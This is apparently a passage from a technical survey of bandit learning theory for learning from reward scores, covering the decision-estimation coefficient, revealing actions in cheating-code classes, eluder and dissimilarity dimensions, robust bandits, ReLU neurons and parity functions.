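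### The lower bound

The DEC also gives a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm. Averaging an algorithm's choices over T rounds when the reference model is true gives a distribution p. By the definition of the DEC, there is a model M under which the regret of p minus γ times the information gained is at least the DEC. If p yields little information, the algorithm's observations are similar under M and the reference model, so it makes similar choices when M is true and incurs that regret.

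This argument leads to a bound of the form

Regret ≥ order of max over γ of min{ T · DEC, γ },

apart from logarithmic factors. For unrelated actions it gives √(AT). There is one restriction. The 2021 proof requires a local version of the DEC, in which the adversary may choose only models whose best reward is at most about γ/T above that of the reference model. Without it the bound would be false for some classes.

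Foster and colleagues call the coefficient "both necessary and sufficient" for sample-efficient learning, which here means that regret can grow more slowly than some fixed power of T below 1. Leaving aside the exact conditions, this is possible if the DEC falls like a power of γ, and impossible if it falls more slowly than every power. This criterion ignores constants, so even a set of 10^470 unrelated texts meets it, because its DEC of about 10^470/γ falls like 1/γ. The paper describes learnability as a coarse property and a basic sanity check.

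The actual bounds contain more information. Foster and colleagues compare the lower bounds from the DEC with the best achievable regret, up to logarithmic factors:

| Reward class | Lower bound from the DEC | Best achievable regret |
|---|---|---|
| A unrelated actions | √(AT) | √(AT) |
| Lipschitz rewards in d dimensions | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) | T^((d+1)/(d+2)) |
| Linear rewards with d features | √(dT) | d√T |

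If rewards are Lipschitz, the rewards of two actions differ by no more than the distance between the actions. This formalizes the idea that similar texts get similar scores, but it helps very little in high dimensions. Ignoring constants, an average regret of 0.1 requires T = 10^(d+2) rounds. For the 4,096-dimensional hidden states mentioned earlier, that is 10^4,098 rounds, far more than the number of possible 100-token responses.

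For linear rewards, the lower bound is too small by a factor of √d. With d = 4,096, it would allow an average regret of 0.1 after about 410,000 scores, whereas a regret of d√T requires 1.7 billion. The missing factor comes from estimation, which appears only in the upper bound. Adding the estimation term to every lower bound would be incorrect, because for unrelated actions the lower bound √(AT) is already right and the upper bound √(AT log A) is slightly too large.

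### A limit in place of a price

Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, brought the two bounds closer together by changing the rules of the game. In their constrained DEC, the adversary pays nothing for information but may choose only models that are hard to tell from the reference model:

dec_ε(𝓜, M₀) = min over p, max over M, of E[ f^M(a_M) − f^M(a) ], subject to E[ D²(M(a), M₀(a)) ] ≤ ε².

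Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret lies between T · dec_ε at ε = √(1/T) and T · dec_ε at ε = √(log N / T). The lower bound now holds for expected regret and for the whole class, not only for models near the reference.

The definition also covers reference models outside the class, and the lock that only opens or stays shut shows why this is necessary. If the reference model is one particular code, the learner can try it, and either the lock opens or the learner finds out that the guess was wrong. The original DEC is therefore zero for any γ of at least 1/2, which would make the lock trivial to open. But a learner that averages over 10,000 equally likely codes has a reference model in which each code opens the lock with probability 1/10,000. This model is outside the class, since no lock with a single correct code behaves that way. With this reference model, the DEC is about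 1 − 0.0003γ, which is still about 0.7 at γ = 1,000.

The bounds still use different values of ε because of the estimation term. If dec_ε is proportional to ε, as it is for unrelated actions, the bounds differ by a factor of √(log N), ignoring logarithms of T. This factor is about 6 when log N = 39, as in the ten-item checklist. The proof of the lower bound compares an algorithm's behaviour under only two models at a time, so it doesn't account for the difficulty of finding the right model among many. That difficulty adds unavoidable regret in some problems, while in others a better algorithm avoids it. Foster and colleagues describe the role of the estimation term as "a deep issue that necessitates future research".

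### Prompts as contexts

A language model sees a prompt before it responds, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. The reward function is now f(x, a), where x is the prompt. E2D needs only one change, which is to solve the game separately for each prompt. Writing F_x for the candidate reward functions on prompt x alone, the bound becomes

Regret ≤ T · max over x of dec_γ(F_x) + γ · (total estimation error).

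The coefficient does not depend on the number of prompts because it measures only the difficulty of exploring responses to a single prompt. The estimation method handles generalization from one prompt to another.

Optimism does not always separate the two in this way. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two actions, which we can think of as a safe and a risky response. Under the true reward function, the safe response always scores 1/2 and the risky one 0. Each alternative function in the class agrees with the true one on all prompts but one, where the risky response scores 1 and the safe one 0. An optimistic learner tries the risky response on every new prompt, because some function that fits all its data gives that response a score of 1. Over a million different prompts, the learner loses 500,000 points. With two actions and about a million functions, log N is 13.8, so the bound for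 E2D with inverse-gap weighting is about 10,500.

With squared-error estimates, this combination is called SquareCB. Foster and Rakhlin list Uber, Adyen and Expedia among its documented users. It takes about A arithmetic operations per round, so it can choose from a shortlist of responses but not from all possible texts.

For larger sets of responses, the reward has to have some structure within each prompt. In *Taming the Monster Every Context*, Qin and Zhang (2026) consider rewards that are linear in d features, with weights that may depend on the prompt. The coefficient is of order d/γ for every prompt, and the regret is of order √(dT log N). In the ten-item checklist example, if the points per item are the same for all prompts, log N is about 39, and an average regret of 0.1 requires roughly 100 × 10 × 39 = 39,000 scores. If each of a million prompts had its own unrelated points, exploration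 would be no harder, but log N would be 39 million and the learner would need 39 billion scores.

Qin and Zhang focus mainly on the estimation method. E2D needs a new estimate in every round, with a guarantee that holds while the learner's behaviour changes, whereas ordinary training fits a model to a fixed batch of data. Their algorithm, OE2D, works in epochs and fits the reward function only to the data from the previous epoch. It needs on the order of log T fits over T rounds, so perhaps 20 for a million rounds, where E2D needs a million. However, OE2D requires the prompts to be independent draws from a fixed distribution.

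OE2D chooses its distribution p by weighing the estimated loss from exploring against coverage, which measures how well data from p would determine the reward of other actions. To compute the coverage of an action, one looks for two functions in the class that differ a lot on that action but little on the data from p. For unrelated actions, the result is about 1/p(i) for action i, and the algorithm minimizes the largest value of

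f̂(i) − E f̂(a) + 1/(γp(i)).

This is nearly the same expression as the adversary's payoff in the four-response example, so it again leads to inverse-gap weighting. The corresponding complexity measure is the decision-offline estimation coefficient (DOEC). Qin and Zhang prove that the DEC is at most the DOEC plus lower-order terms, and that a distribution with a small DOEC also guarantees a small DEC. The DOEC is small, for instance, when the eluder dimension is small for each prompt. In such cases, learning in batches does not require a new kind of exploration.

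### Judgement outside the class

All of these bounds assume realizability, but human judgement may well lie outside any class that a developer writes down. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) argue in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that realizability works only if the learner is more expressive than its environment, so it fails when the environment contains agents at least as powerful as the learner. This may be the case for a model that learns from scores given by people or by a stronger AI system.

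A common remedy is to add a term to the regret bound that grows with T and with the distance between the true rewards and the class, so the average regret no longer goes to zero. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that this approach typically needs the class to approximate the truth well everywhere, while realistic approximations are often accurate only in particular regions. This is a serious problem for text, because a learner that searches for high scores may well produce responses unlike any the developer had in mind.

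Appel and Kosoy instead allow a model to describe the environment only partially. Their robust models assign to each action a convex set of reward distributions. In every round, the environment may pick any distribution from the set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. A model counts as true if the environment always picks from the model's sets. For example, a model might require only that accurate responses score at least 0.6 on average. It can be true even if the grader also cares about tone, becomes stricter when tired, or reacts to the learner's earlier responses.

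The learner's goal also becomes weaker, because regret now compares its rewards with the maximin value, the highest average reward it could guarantee if it knew the true model but not what the environment would do. In the example, this value might be 0.6. If polite and accurate responses score 0.9, a learner that averages 0.6 still has no regret with respect to this model. It would have regret only if the class contained another true model with a higher maximin value. The class therefore needs a model that is both true and informative. The model "all scores lie between 0 and 1" is true of every grader on that scale, but a learner that knew only this could not guarantee an average above 0.

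Appel and Kosoy adapt the constrained DEC to this setting and call the result the fuzzy DEC. A robust model now counts as close to the learner's beliefs if it could have produced them, even if it also allows many other outcomes. The hard limit on information becomes a gradual one. Their version of E2D satisfies

Regret ≤ 2T · dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T),

where δ is the probability that the estimates fail and β bounds the estimation error. For a finite class, β is of order log(N/δ).

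The term α is new and limits how much the estimates can exaggerate rewards. Suppose the true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for an action, the action always yields 0.8, and the learner predicts 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the model but too high. Appel and Kosoy address this with an estimation method that works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor that bets against predictions inconsistent with it, and an additional pessimistic bettor makes money when predicted rewards are too high. This keeps α at order √T.

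The matching lower bound is weaker than in the ordinary setting. If the fuzzy DEC shrinks like √ε, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4) but the lower bound is only of order √T, even ignoring estimation error. The two bounds still determine whether regret can grow as a power of T with exponent below 1, provided that estimation is feasible. For robust linear bandits, where linear equations define the sets of distributions, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret bound of order √T that grows linearly with the dimension of the class, whereas an earlier bound grew with its square. The new bound also includes geometric factors, one of which becomes large when the sets barely touch the edge of the space of possible distributions.

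Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found that a learner can solve one special case of the robust linear problem in polynomial time, with regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. In this case, the set of actions and the set of outcomes are both balls. They also proved that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard.

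## A reward class with actions that reveal the answer

An optimistic learner plays only actions that could be the best. A learner guided by the DEC also plays actions that can never be the best but reveal which action is.

Suppose there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 ordinary actions, each numbered with 20 binary digits. One of them gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. There are also 20 revealing actions. The i-th revealing action gives −1 if the i-th digit of the best action's number is 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner knows these rules but not which action is best, so its reward class has 1,048,576 functions, one for each possible best action. Without noise, the learner can play each revealing action once, read off the number and play the best action from round 21 on.

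Foster and Rakhlin call this class a cheating code. In their version, the ordinary actions can have any average rewards between 0 and 1. The idea goes back to *Bandits, Query Learning, and the Haystack Dimension* (Amin, Kearns and Syed, 2010), which uses 2^n candidates for the best action and n other actions that each reveal one binary digit of the best action's index.

### Why optimism never plays the revealing actions

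The highest plausible reward is at most 0 for a revealing action, because no function in the class gives it more, and 1 for an ordinary action that the learner has not ruled out. An optimistic learner therefore plays an untried ordinary action. If the reward is 0, the learner can discard only the function that makes this action the best. After 1,000 failures, 1,047,576 ordinary actions remain, and the revealing actions still rank below all of them. The learner needs about half a million rounds on average to find the best action, and about a million at worst. Noise makes the search longer, since a single low reward no longer rules out an action.

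Thompson sampling fails for the same reason, since a revealing action is not the best one under any function it could sample. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives a simpler example, in which a single extra action pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the index of the best action. Playing the extra action once would reveal θ, but Thompson sampling never plays it.

The example also works without negative rewards. *Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (Jun and Zhang, 2020) analyses a version in which the revealing actions give a reward of either 0 or Λ, with Λ at most 1/2. The best action gives 1 and the other ordinary actions give 1 − ε, but the class also contains functions in which one of those others gives 1 + ε, so an optimistic learner keeps trying them. With K actions and n rounds, its regret bound is of order (K/ε) · log n, whereas a learner that uses the revealing actions can achieve (log₂K/Λ²)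 · log n. For a million actions, ε = 0.01 and Λ = 1/2, the factors multiplying log n are about 100 million and 80.

Jun and Zhang's algorithm picks a pessimistic hypothesis, one that fits the data but has a low maximum reward, and plays the actions that would be informative if it were true. The observed rewards rule out either this hypothesis or the optimistic ones.

### The eluder dimension of the cheating code

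Without the revealing actions, this class has the same form as the lock that only opens or stays shut, but with 1,048,576 codes instead of 10,000. As with the lock, all but one of the ordinary actions can form a sequence in which each is independent of the earlier ones, so the eluder dimension is at least 1,048,575. This is also the upper bound for the variant that compares each function with the true one.

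Adding actions to a problem can never reduce the eluder dimension, because every sequence that was available before is still available. If a sequence began with the 20 revealing actions, nothing would remain uncertain after them, but the longest sequence leaves them out.

The logarithm of the class size is 13.9, so, ignoring constants, the regret bound √(dim · log N · T) falls below T only after about 14.5 million rounds. The bound describes an optimistic learner's behavior reasonably well, but it greatly overstates the difficulty of the problem.

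### The DEC of the cheating code

In the game that defines the DEC, the learner receives credit for information, which can offset a revealing action's low reward. Foster and Rakhlin bound the value of the game using a simple distribution over actions. Let f̂ be the reference function, which we assume is in the class. The learner plays the best action under f̂ with probability 1 − q and otherwise picks one of the 20 revealing actions at random.

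If the adversary chooses a function with the same best action as f̂, the learner loses reward only when it plays a revealing action. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the learner's regret is at most 2q.

If the adversary chooses a different best action, the regret could be as large as 2. But the two actions' numbers differ in at least one binary digit. The learner plays the revealing action for that digit with probability q/20, and the squared difference in reward for that action is 1, so the learner's credit is at least γq/20.

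Setting q = 40/γ makes this credit equal to 2, which cancels the regret. The remaining case gives

DEC ≤ 2q = 80/γ.

At γ = 4,000, the learner plays revealing actions in 1% of rounds and the value of the game is at most 0.02. Without the revealing actions, and with a reference function that averages over the whole class, the value would be above 0.99. Foster and Rakhlin note that when the revealing actions are available, a slightly different distribution gives a bound of the same order for such reference functions.

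When rewards are noisy, the learner has to repeat each revealing action. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The learner can average several plays of each revealing action and check whether the average is closer to 0 or to −1. With 44 plays of each, it gets all 20 digits right with 99% probability. This takes 880 rounds and incurs at most 1,760 in regret. If the digits are right, the learner incurs no regret afterwards.

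The basic E2D algorithm is less efficient because it spreads its revealing actions thinly over all T rounds. Its regret bound is of order √(20 · log N · T), which grows with T. The constrained DEC gives a bound that does not. With an information limit of ε², the learner must play revealing actions with probability of order 20ε² to exclude every function with a different best action, and its regret per round is of the same order. Setting ε² = log N / T and multiplying by T gives a total of about 20 · log N.

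Foster and colleagues suggest why confidence sets do not lead to bounds on the DEC. An optimistic learner acts on its estimation error for past data, whereas the DEC depends on the error under the distribution the learner is about to play. They leave open whether this difference is fundamental.

*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) counted information as a benefit before the DEC was introduced. It proposed a rule that minimizes the ratio of squared expected regret to the expected information about which action is best. Foster and colleagues prove that if this ratio is at most I in the worst case, a Bayesian form of the DEC is at most I/(4γ). The converse is false because, for Lipschitz rewards, the ratio can be infinite while the DEC remains finite.

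### Why no dimension of this kind can work

Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* that no definition in a broad family can repair the eluder dimension. The family consists of dimensions with finite character, which means that a finite set of actions, together with the rewards that functions in the class give them, is enough to prove that the dimension is at least d. The eluder dimension has this property, and so does the VC dimension, for which d inputs and their 2^d labellings are enough.

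A dimension characterizes bandit learnability if a large value always means that the learner needs many queries to find a near-best action, and a small value always means that it needs few. Brukhim and colleagues show that no dimension with finite character does this when rewards are free of noise. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any class whose dimension is at least d. By finite character, some set of d actions and the rewards on them prove this.
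2. Choose an action x₀ outside this set. Change every function at x₀ only, so that its reward there encodes the location of its best action among the others.
3. The rewards on the d original actions have not changed, so the new class also has a dimension of at least d. But the learner can now play x₀, decode the location and play the action it finds there. The better of the two is the best action overall.

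For every positive integer d, there is thus a class with eluder dimension at least d that needs only two queries. For example, suppose there are a million actions numbered from 000000 to 999999, one of which pays 1 while the others pay 0. An additional action pays a decimal whose digits are the number of the best action, such as 0.417302 if the best action is number 417302. The eluder dimension is still at least 999,999, but querying the additional action once reveals the best action.

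The argument requires at least as many possible reward values as actions, so that a single reward can identify any action. It works for finite classes and uses only elementary set theory. By contrast, an earlier paper, *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* (Hanneke and Yang, 2023), constructs classes for which the standard axioms of set theory do not determine whether a learner can succeed.

The theorem does not apply to the DEC because the DEC involves a minimum over all distributions on actions, so a single new action can reduce it. The haystack dimension of Amin and colleagues also takes every available action into account. A query eliminates a function if the answer contradicts the function or if the query was the function's best action. For each group of functions, take the largest share that a single query is guaranteed to eliminate. The haystack dimension is 1 divided by the smallest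 such share over all groups. For the million ordinary actions alone, it is 1,048,576, because each query may eliminate only one function. With the 20 revealing actions added, it lies between 20 and 40.

### How noise changes the picture

An action that reveals the best action through a single reward is very sensitive to noise. In the example with six decimal digits, if the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the learner would have to average trillions of plays to read the last digit, so trying all the ordinary actions would be quicker.

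Combining the two methods takes fewer queries than using either alone. Brukhim and colleagues study a class with K ordinary actions and one revealing action whose reward is proportional to the best action's number. The learner plays the revealing action often enough to narrow the choice to about K^(2/3) candidates, then tests those. This takes on the order of K^(2/3) queries in total, up to logarithmic factors, or about 10,000 for a million actions. They also give a class with infinitely many actions that can be learned with one query when there is no noise, but cannot be learned with any amount of Gaussian noise. The 20-action code tolerates noise much better because each of its rewards encodes only one binary digit.

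A simple criterion for learnability does exist when there is enough noise. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2024) allows any noise that keeps rewards between 0 and 1, and shows that a class is then learnable if and only if its generalized maximin volume is positive for every tolerance. This volume is the highest probability of choosing an action within the tolerance of the best that a single sampling distribution can guarantee for every function in the class.

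However, the volume only loosely determines how many queries a learner needs. If the volume is v, the learner needs between about log(1/v) and 1/v queries, up to factors for accuracy and confidence, and Hanneke and Wang show that every rate in between occurs. In the cheating code, v is 2^−20 with or without the revealing actions, since those are never near-best. Yet adding them reduces the number of queries needed from about a million to about 20, the two ends of the range.

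Hanneke and Wang also show that the learner may have to choose each revealing action based on the rewards of earlier ones. In their example, the revealing actions form a binary tree. The first has a reward of 1/3 or 2/3, which indicates whether to go left or right, and so on at each later step. Revealing actions off the correct path pay 0. With 2^20 possible endpoints, an adaptive learner needs about 20 steps, each repeated to average out the noise. A learner that fixes all its queries in advance needs on the order of 100,000 queries, even without noise. With the cheating code, the learner can fix its queries in advance because the same 20 actions work whatever their rewards are.

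### Two queries and no fast algorithm

A learner may need very few scores but still be unable to work out in reasonable time which actions to try. Brukhim and colleagues prove this with a class built on logical formulas in n yes-or-no variables. Deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, meaning values for the variables that make it true, is a standard NP-complete problem.

The class has one starting action, whose reward encodes a formula, one action for each of the 2^n assignments, and another 2^n actions that are candidates for the best action. If the formula is satisfiable, the first satisfying assignment may have a small reward that encodes the number of the best candidate. That candidate has reward 1, and all remaining actions have reward 0. The class also contains functions in which every action except the starting one has reward 0.

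Two queries are always enough. The learner plays the starting action, decodes the formula, and searches through the assignments without further queries until it finds the first one that works. It then plays this assignment. The reward either gives the number of the best candidate or is 0, in which case the starting action is best.

Suppose that some algorithm could always find the best action in polynomial time. We could then test whether a formula is satisfiable by running the algorithm and answering its queries ourselves, giving the code of the formula for the starting action and 0 for everything else, and checking every assignment it tries. Until it tries a satisfying assignment, it has no information about which of the 2^n candidates is best, so it can succeed only by trying one or by an extremely lucky guess. The run therefore produces a satisfying assignment at least half the time if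 the formula is satisfiable, and never if it is not. This would be a randomized polynomial-time method for an NP-complete problem that never wrongly answers "yes", which would imply RP = NP. Complexity theorists generally believe that RP = NP is false.

For this class, efficient algorithms can find a function that fits the data, predict rewards with a total squared error of at most 3, and find the best action of any function whose description is given, so the difficulty does not come from estimation. The difficulty also remains when rewards are noisy. Brukhim and colleagues note that a similar class with a noise variance of 1 needs on the order of n² queries, up to logarithmic factors, and is just as hard computationally.

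The DEC of the noise-free class is small. Take a reference model from the class with a satisfiable formula and a best candidate. Let the learner play the starting action and the first satisfying assignment with probability 1/(2γ) each, and the best candidate otherwise. Any other model in the class gives a different reward on at least one of the starting action and this assignment. Different noise-free rewards have a squared Hellinger distance of 2, so the learner's credit is at least 1, which is at least as large as any possible regret. If the reference model is true, the regret is at most 1/γ. The DEC at this reference is therefore at most 1/γ, but the learner has to find the satisfying assignment to compute the distribution.

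A small DEC thus means that few scores can suffice, but it doesn't limit computing time. For n = 1,560, the class has about as many actions as there are responses of 100 tokens, so a brute-force search would be infeasible. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, and computers solve many large formulas that arise in practice. It rules out a general method for turning every small DEC into a fast algorithm, but leaves open whether a fast algorithm exists for rewards over text.

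### What a revealing action could be for text

None of these papers constructs revealing actions for text, so the example here is made up. Suppose a user has 20 yes-or-no preferences, such as formal or informal language and metric or imperial units, and is satisfied only with a response that matches all of them. A diagnostic answer could be a single formal sentence that leaves the question unanswered. It would score low either way, but lower if the user disliked formal language. A clarifying question could work the same way if its score depended on the preference it asked about. In practice the user would probably reply in words, which would give more information than a score.

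If such a code existed for all 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, it would need 1,561 binary digits. With the same noise as before, 77 scores per digit, or about 120,000 in total, would be enough to get every digit right with 99% probability. That is far fewer than the 1.7 billion estimated earlier for linear rewards with 4,096 features.

However, the learner would have to know in advance, through the reward class, what each diagnostic score implies about all the other responses. If a user scored the formal sentence low because it was short, the learner would infer the wrong preference and might settle permanently on a bad response. A small DEC does not protect against this, because its guarantees assume realizability.

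Ordinary training could also eliminate such responses. Policy gradient methods, which are widely used to train language models, make high-scoring outputs more likely, and a diagnostic answer scores poorly by design. Foster and Rakhlin point out that existing guarantees for these methods hold only if the training data already covers the relevant situations.

Diagnostic answers can also be poor responses. During training, a poor response wastes little beyond the overseer's time, but in deployment it goes to someone who wanted a useful answer. Brukhim and colleagues prove that finding the best action can conflict with keeping regret low. For any d, they construct a class in which a learner can find the best action in at most 80d queries. However, any learner guaranteed to find it within a fixed number of rounds, with probability at least 3/4, has regret of at least d/128 for some function in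 the class. Another algorithm keeps regret to order √(T log T) on the same class, but over short horizons it cannot also guarantee finding the best action.

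## A single ReLU neuron and parity functions

For linear rewards, the eluder dimension is close to the number of features, but for other classes it can be far larger or far smaller. For a single ReLU neuron with d inputs, it can grow exponentially with d. Parity functions are the opposite case, because d well-chosen scores are enough to identify any one of them, while a linear model needs 2^d features to represent the whole class.

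### A neuron with a bias

A common kind of artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, subtracts a threshold and replaces negative results with zero. The last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. As a reward function, the neuron is

f_θ(a) = max(0, ⟨θ, a⟩ − b), with ⟨θ, a⟩ = θ₁a₁ + … + θ_d a_d.

Here the action a and the unknown weights θ are vectors of length 1, and the known threshold b, called the bias, lies between 0 and 1.

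Suppose b = 0.9. The reward is highest at a = θ, where it is 0.1, and it is zero for every action more than about 26 degrees away from θ. The actions with a positive reward form a cap around θ. On an ordinary globe, where d = 3, this cap covers 5% of the surface. In d dimensions its share is at most

½ · (1 − b²)^((d−1)/2),

which for d = 20 is less than one part in 14 million.

This makes it easy to find a long sequence of independent actions. We pick directions one at a time, each outside the caps around all the earlier ones. The caps are so small that fewer than 14 million of them cannot cover the sphere, so we can pick at least 14 million directions. Any two of them have an inner product of at most b, so the neuron that peaks at one direction gives zero at all the others. Suppose one of these neurons is the true reward function and the other directions are the sequence of actions. At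 each new action, the neuron that peaks there agrees with the true function on all earlier actions but differs from it by 0.1 on the new one. For any accuracy below 0.1, the eluder dimension is therefore at least about 14 million. By comparison, the upper bound of 56d from an earlier section is about 1,100 for linear rewards with 20 features, even at an accuracy of 0.01.

Li and colleagues prove a lower bound of (R/4ε)^(d/2) at accuracy ε, where R limits the combined size of the weights and the bias. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2022) states a larger bound, of order ε^−(d−1), and also states that any method needs on the order of ε^−(d−2) samples to find a near-best action. Both of the paper's exponents look about twice too large, though the growth is exponential in d either way. Its proofs use peaks of height ε in directions at least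 ε apart, but a neuron is zero at another's peak only if the two directions are at least √(2ε) apart. With d = 20 and ε = 0.1, the paper's formula for the samples gives 10^18, while the count above gives 14 million.

### Why no method can avoid the search

A large eluder dimension does not prove that a problem is hard, as the cheating code showed, but the neuron with a large bias is hard. Suppose that θ is a random direction and there is no noise. Until the learner sees its first positive score, it has seen only zeros, which almost any θ would have produced, so each try has at most a one in 14 million chance of landing in the cap. After 7 million tries, the chance of having seen a positive score is at most one half, whatever rule the learner follows.

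The only difficulty is finding a first action inside the cap. The reward is linear there, so noiseless scores from d different actions in the cap determine θ.

The DEC agrees. Foster and colleagues show that with a suitable bias, between 1/2 and 1, it is at least

min{ e^(d/8) / (24γ), 1/8 }.

In their proof, too, the learner gains information only inside the cap, and a random cap contains almost none of the actions the learner plays. The bound is weak for 20 features, because e^(20/8) is about 12. For the 4,096-dimensional hidden states considered earlier, it guarantees a DEC of at least 1/8 for γ up to about 10^221.

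### The same neuron upside down

The shape of the reward matters more than the presence of a ReLU. Foster and Rakhlin consider the class

f_θ(a) = 1 − max(0, ⟨θ, a⟩),

where a and θ can be any vectors of length at most 1. There is no separate bias, but one of the features can act as one. Let the last feature of every action be √(1/3) and the last weight −√(1/3), and let the remaining parts be √(2/3) times unit vectors u and v. Then

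⟨θ, a⟩ = (2/3) · (⟨u, v⟩ − 1/2).

On these actions, the class contains neurons with a bias of 1/2, flipped vertically. The earlier construction works again, so the eluder dimension is exponential for any accuracy below 1/3.

Each function now has a narrow dip where the biased neuron had a narrow peak. The flat region, where the learner gets no information about θ, has the highest possible reward, so the learner has little need to locate the dip as long as it avoids it. If the zero vector is an available action, it is optimal for every θ, and the learner does not need to explore.

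For other convex action sets the problem is not trivial, but the rewards are concave, so moving in a straight line towards a best action never lowers the reward. Foster and Rakhlin report that for concave rewards with slope at most 1, the DEC is of order d⁴/γ, up to logarithmic factors. The E2D algorithm then has regret of order √T times a power of d.

Optimism can improve on the eluder bound here, at least without noise, although they present this as a case that requires a different algorithm. Any reward below 1 reveals ⟨θ, a⟩ exactly, because the neuron is linear there. If a later action is a linear combination of actions with such rewards, the learner already knows its reward, and an optimistic learner will choose it only if it is optimal. An optimistic learner therefore chooses a suboptimal action at most d times. The eluder bound is loose here because the eluder dimension counts uncertainty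 about actions that an optimistic learner would never need to check, whereas in the cheating code the problem was optimism itself.

### The dissimilarity dimension

Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation*, propose a measure that leaves out much of this irrelevant uncertainty. Fix a target reward α and an accuracy ε. The dissimilarity dimension is the length m of the longest list of pairs (f₁, a₁), …, (f_m, a_m) with two properties:

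- Each action is good under its own function, so fᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ α.
- Each action is poor under all later functions, and about equally poor. For some c ≤ α − ε, every fⱼ(aᵢ) with j > i lies within ε/√m of c.

The list resembles a series of failures by an optimistic learner. The learner plays aᵢ because fᵢ predicts a high reward for it, gets a low one, and moves on to a function that fits this low reward but predicts a high reward for another action. Uncertainty about an action does not lengthen the list if no candidate function predicts a high reward for that action.

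Brukhim and colleagues prove that the dissimilarity dimension is at most nine times the eluder dimension, measured at a slightly finer accuracy, and that it can be much smaller. In their example, the actions form a circle. Every reward function is linear on the part of the circle that contains its best action, but on another part it can take the values +ε or −ε at any N points. The eluder dimension is at least N, which can be arbitrarily large, while the dissimilarity dimension is at most 16.

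Their measure also works for the upside-down neuron. In any list of the required kind, later functions give aᵢ a reward below 1, so ⟨θⱼ, aᵢ⟩ is positive and the neuron is linear there. The same list therefore meets both conditions for the linear functions 1 − ⟨θ, a⟩. The eluder dimension of a linear class is at most of order d log(1/ε), so the length of the list is too.

The regret bound of Brukhim and colleagues for an optimistic learner is of order dim^1.25 · √(CT), even with noise, where C is roughly the logarithm of the covering number. For the upside-down neuron, the bound is about d^1.75 · √T. With 4,096 features, an average regret of 0.1 would take about 4 × 10^14 scores, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is far too many to collect, but the number grows polynomially with d rather than exponentially.

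Brukhim and colleagues point out that the dissimilarity dimension remains exponential for the neuron with a large bias. Any correct measure must be large in this case, because no method can find the cap quickly.

### Parities

A lamp is connected to some of four switches. Flipping a connected switch turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. The lamp is on when all four switches are up. A learner who can set the switches and look at the lamp wants to know which switches are connected.

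Let xᵢ be 1 if switch i is up and −1 if it is down, and let the reward be 1 if the lamp is on and −1 if it is off. If S is the set of connected switches, the reward is the product of xᵢ over all i in S. For example, if switches 1 and 3 are connected, the reward is x₁x₃. Such a function is called a parity because it depends only on whether the number of connected switches that are down is even or odd. With four switches, there are 16 settings and 16 parities.

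| Switch that is down | Lamp | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | connected |
| 2 | on | not connected |
| 3 | off | connected |
| 4 | on | not connected |

After these four tries, the learner can predict the lamp for the 11 settings with at least two switches down. For example, the lamp is on with switches 1 and 3 down, and off with switches 1, 2 and 4 down.

No other choice of settings can keep the learner uncertain for longer. Suppose the learner tries one setting with only switches 1 and 2 down and another with only 2 and 3 down. The product of the two rewards is the reward for having only 1 and 3 down, because switch 2 appears twice and cancels. A setting is independent of the earlier ones only if no such combination of them produces it. This is linear independence in arithmetic modulo 2, so a sequence in which each setting is independent of the earlier ones has at most d settings.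 Li and colleagues conclude that the eluder dimension of parities on d bits is at most d.

Parities are far from linear in ordinary arithmetic. Any two different parities on four bits agree on exactly eight of the 16 settings, so their vectors of 16 rewards are orthogonal. A linear model therefore needs 16 features to represent all the parities on four bits, and 2^d features for d bits.

One might hope to do better with a generalized linear model, which passes the weighted sum through a fixed function σ, called the link:

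f(a) = σ(⟨w, φ(a)⟩).

Li and colleagues define the generalized rank of a class as the smallest number of features with which a generalized linear model can represent every function in it, using weights of bounded size. For parities on d bits, they show that the rank is at least 2^(d/2) − 1 for any link that never decreases and has a slope of at most 1. The model would have to separate "on" from "off" by a threshold on the weighted sum, and a known theorem shows that this takes exponentially many features. The bound is only 3 for four bits, but it is about 10^15 for 100 bits, where the eluder dimension is at most 100.

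Earlier bounds on the eluder dimension mostly relied on generalized linear models. If the slope of the link function always lies between μ > 0 and L, the eluder dimension is at most of order (L²/μ²) · d log(1/ε). Li and colleagues asked whether every class with a small eluder dimension is essentially a generalized linear model, and parities show that the answer is no. The biased neuron shows that the bound needs μ > 0. Its generalized rank is at most d + 1, but a ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs, so the bound does not apply.

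The lamp is a trivial bandit problem because the learner knows from the start that it is on when all the switches are up. Suppose instead that the learner doesn't know whether the lamp starts on or off. This adds one unknown bit, so the eluder dimension is at most d + 1. If the lamp is off at first, the learner can put down one switch at a time until it comes on.

### What makes the dimension large for yes-or-no rewards

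When rewards take only two values, Li and colleagues trace a large eluder dimension to two simple patterns. Each action in an eluder sequence has a function that matches the true function on all earlier actions, differs from it on this one, and can take any values on later ones.

If each function also agrees with the truth on all later actions, it differs from the truth at only one action in the sequence. The length of the longest such sequence is the star number, which is large for the lock that only opens or stays shut. If each function instead differs from the truth on all later actions, the length of the longest such sequence is the threshold dimension, which is large for the door that opens to any push above an unknown strength.

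Both numbers are at most the eluder dimension, since they count special cases of its sequences. In the other direction, Li and colleagues prove that

eluder dimension ≤ 4^max(star number, threshold dimension).

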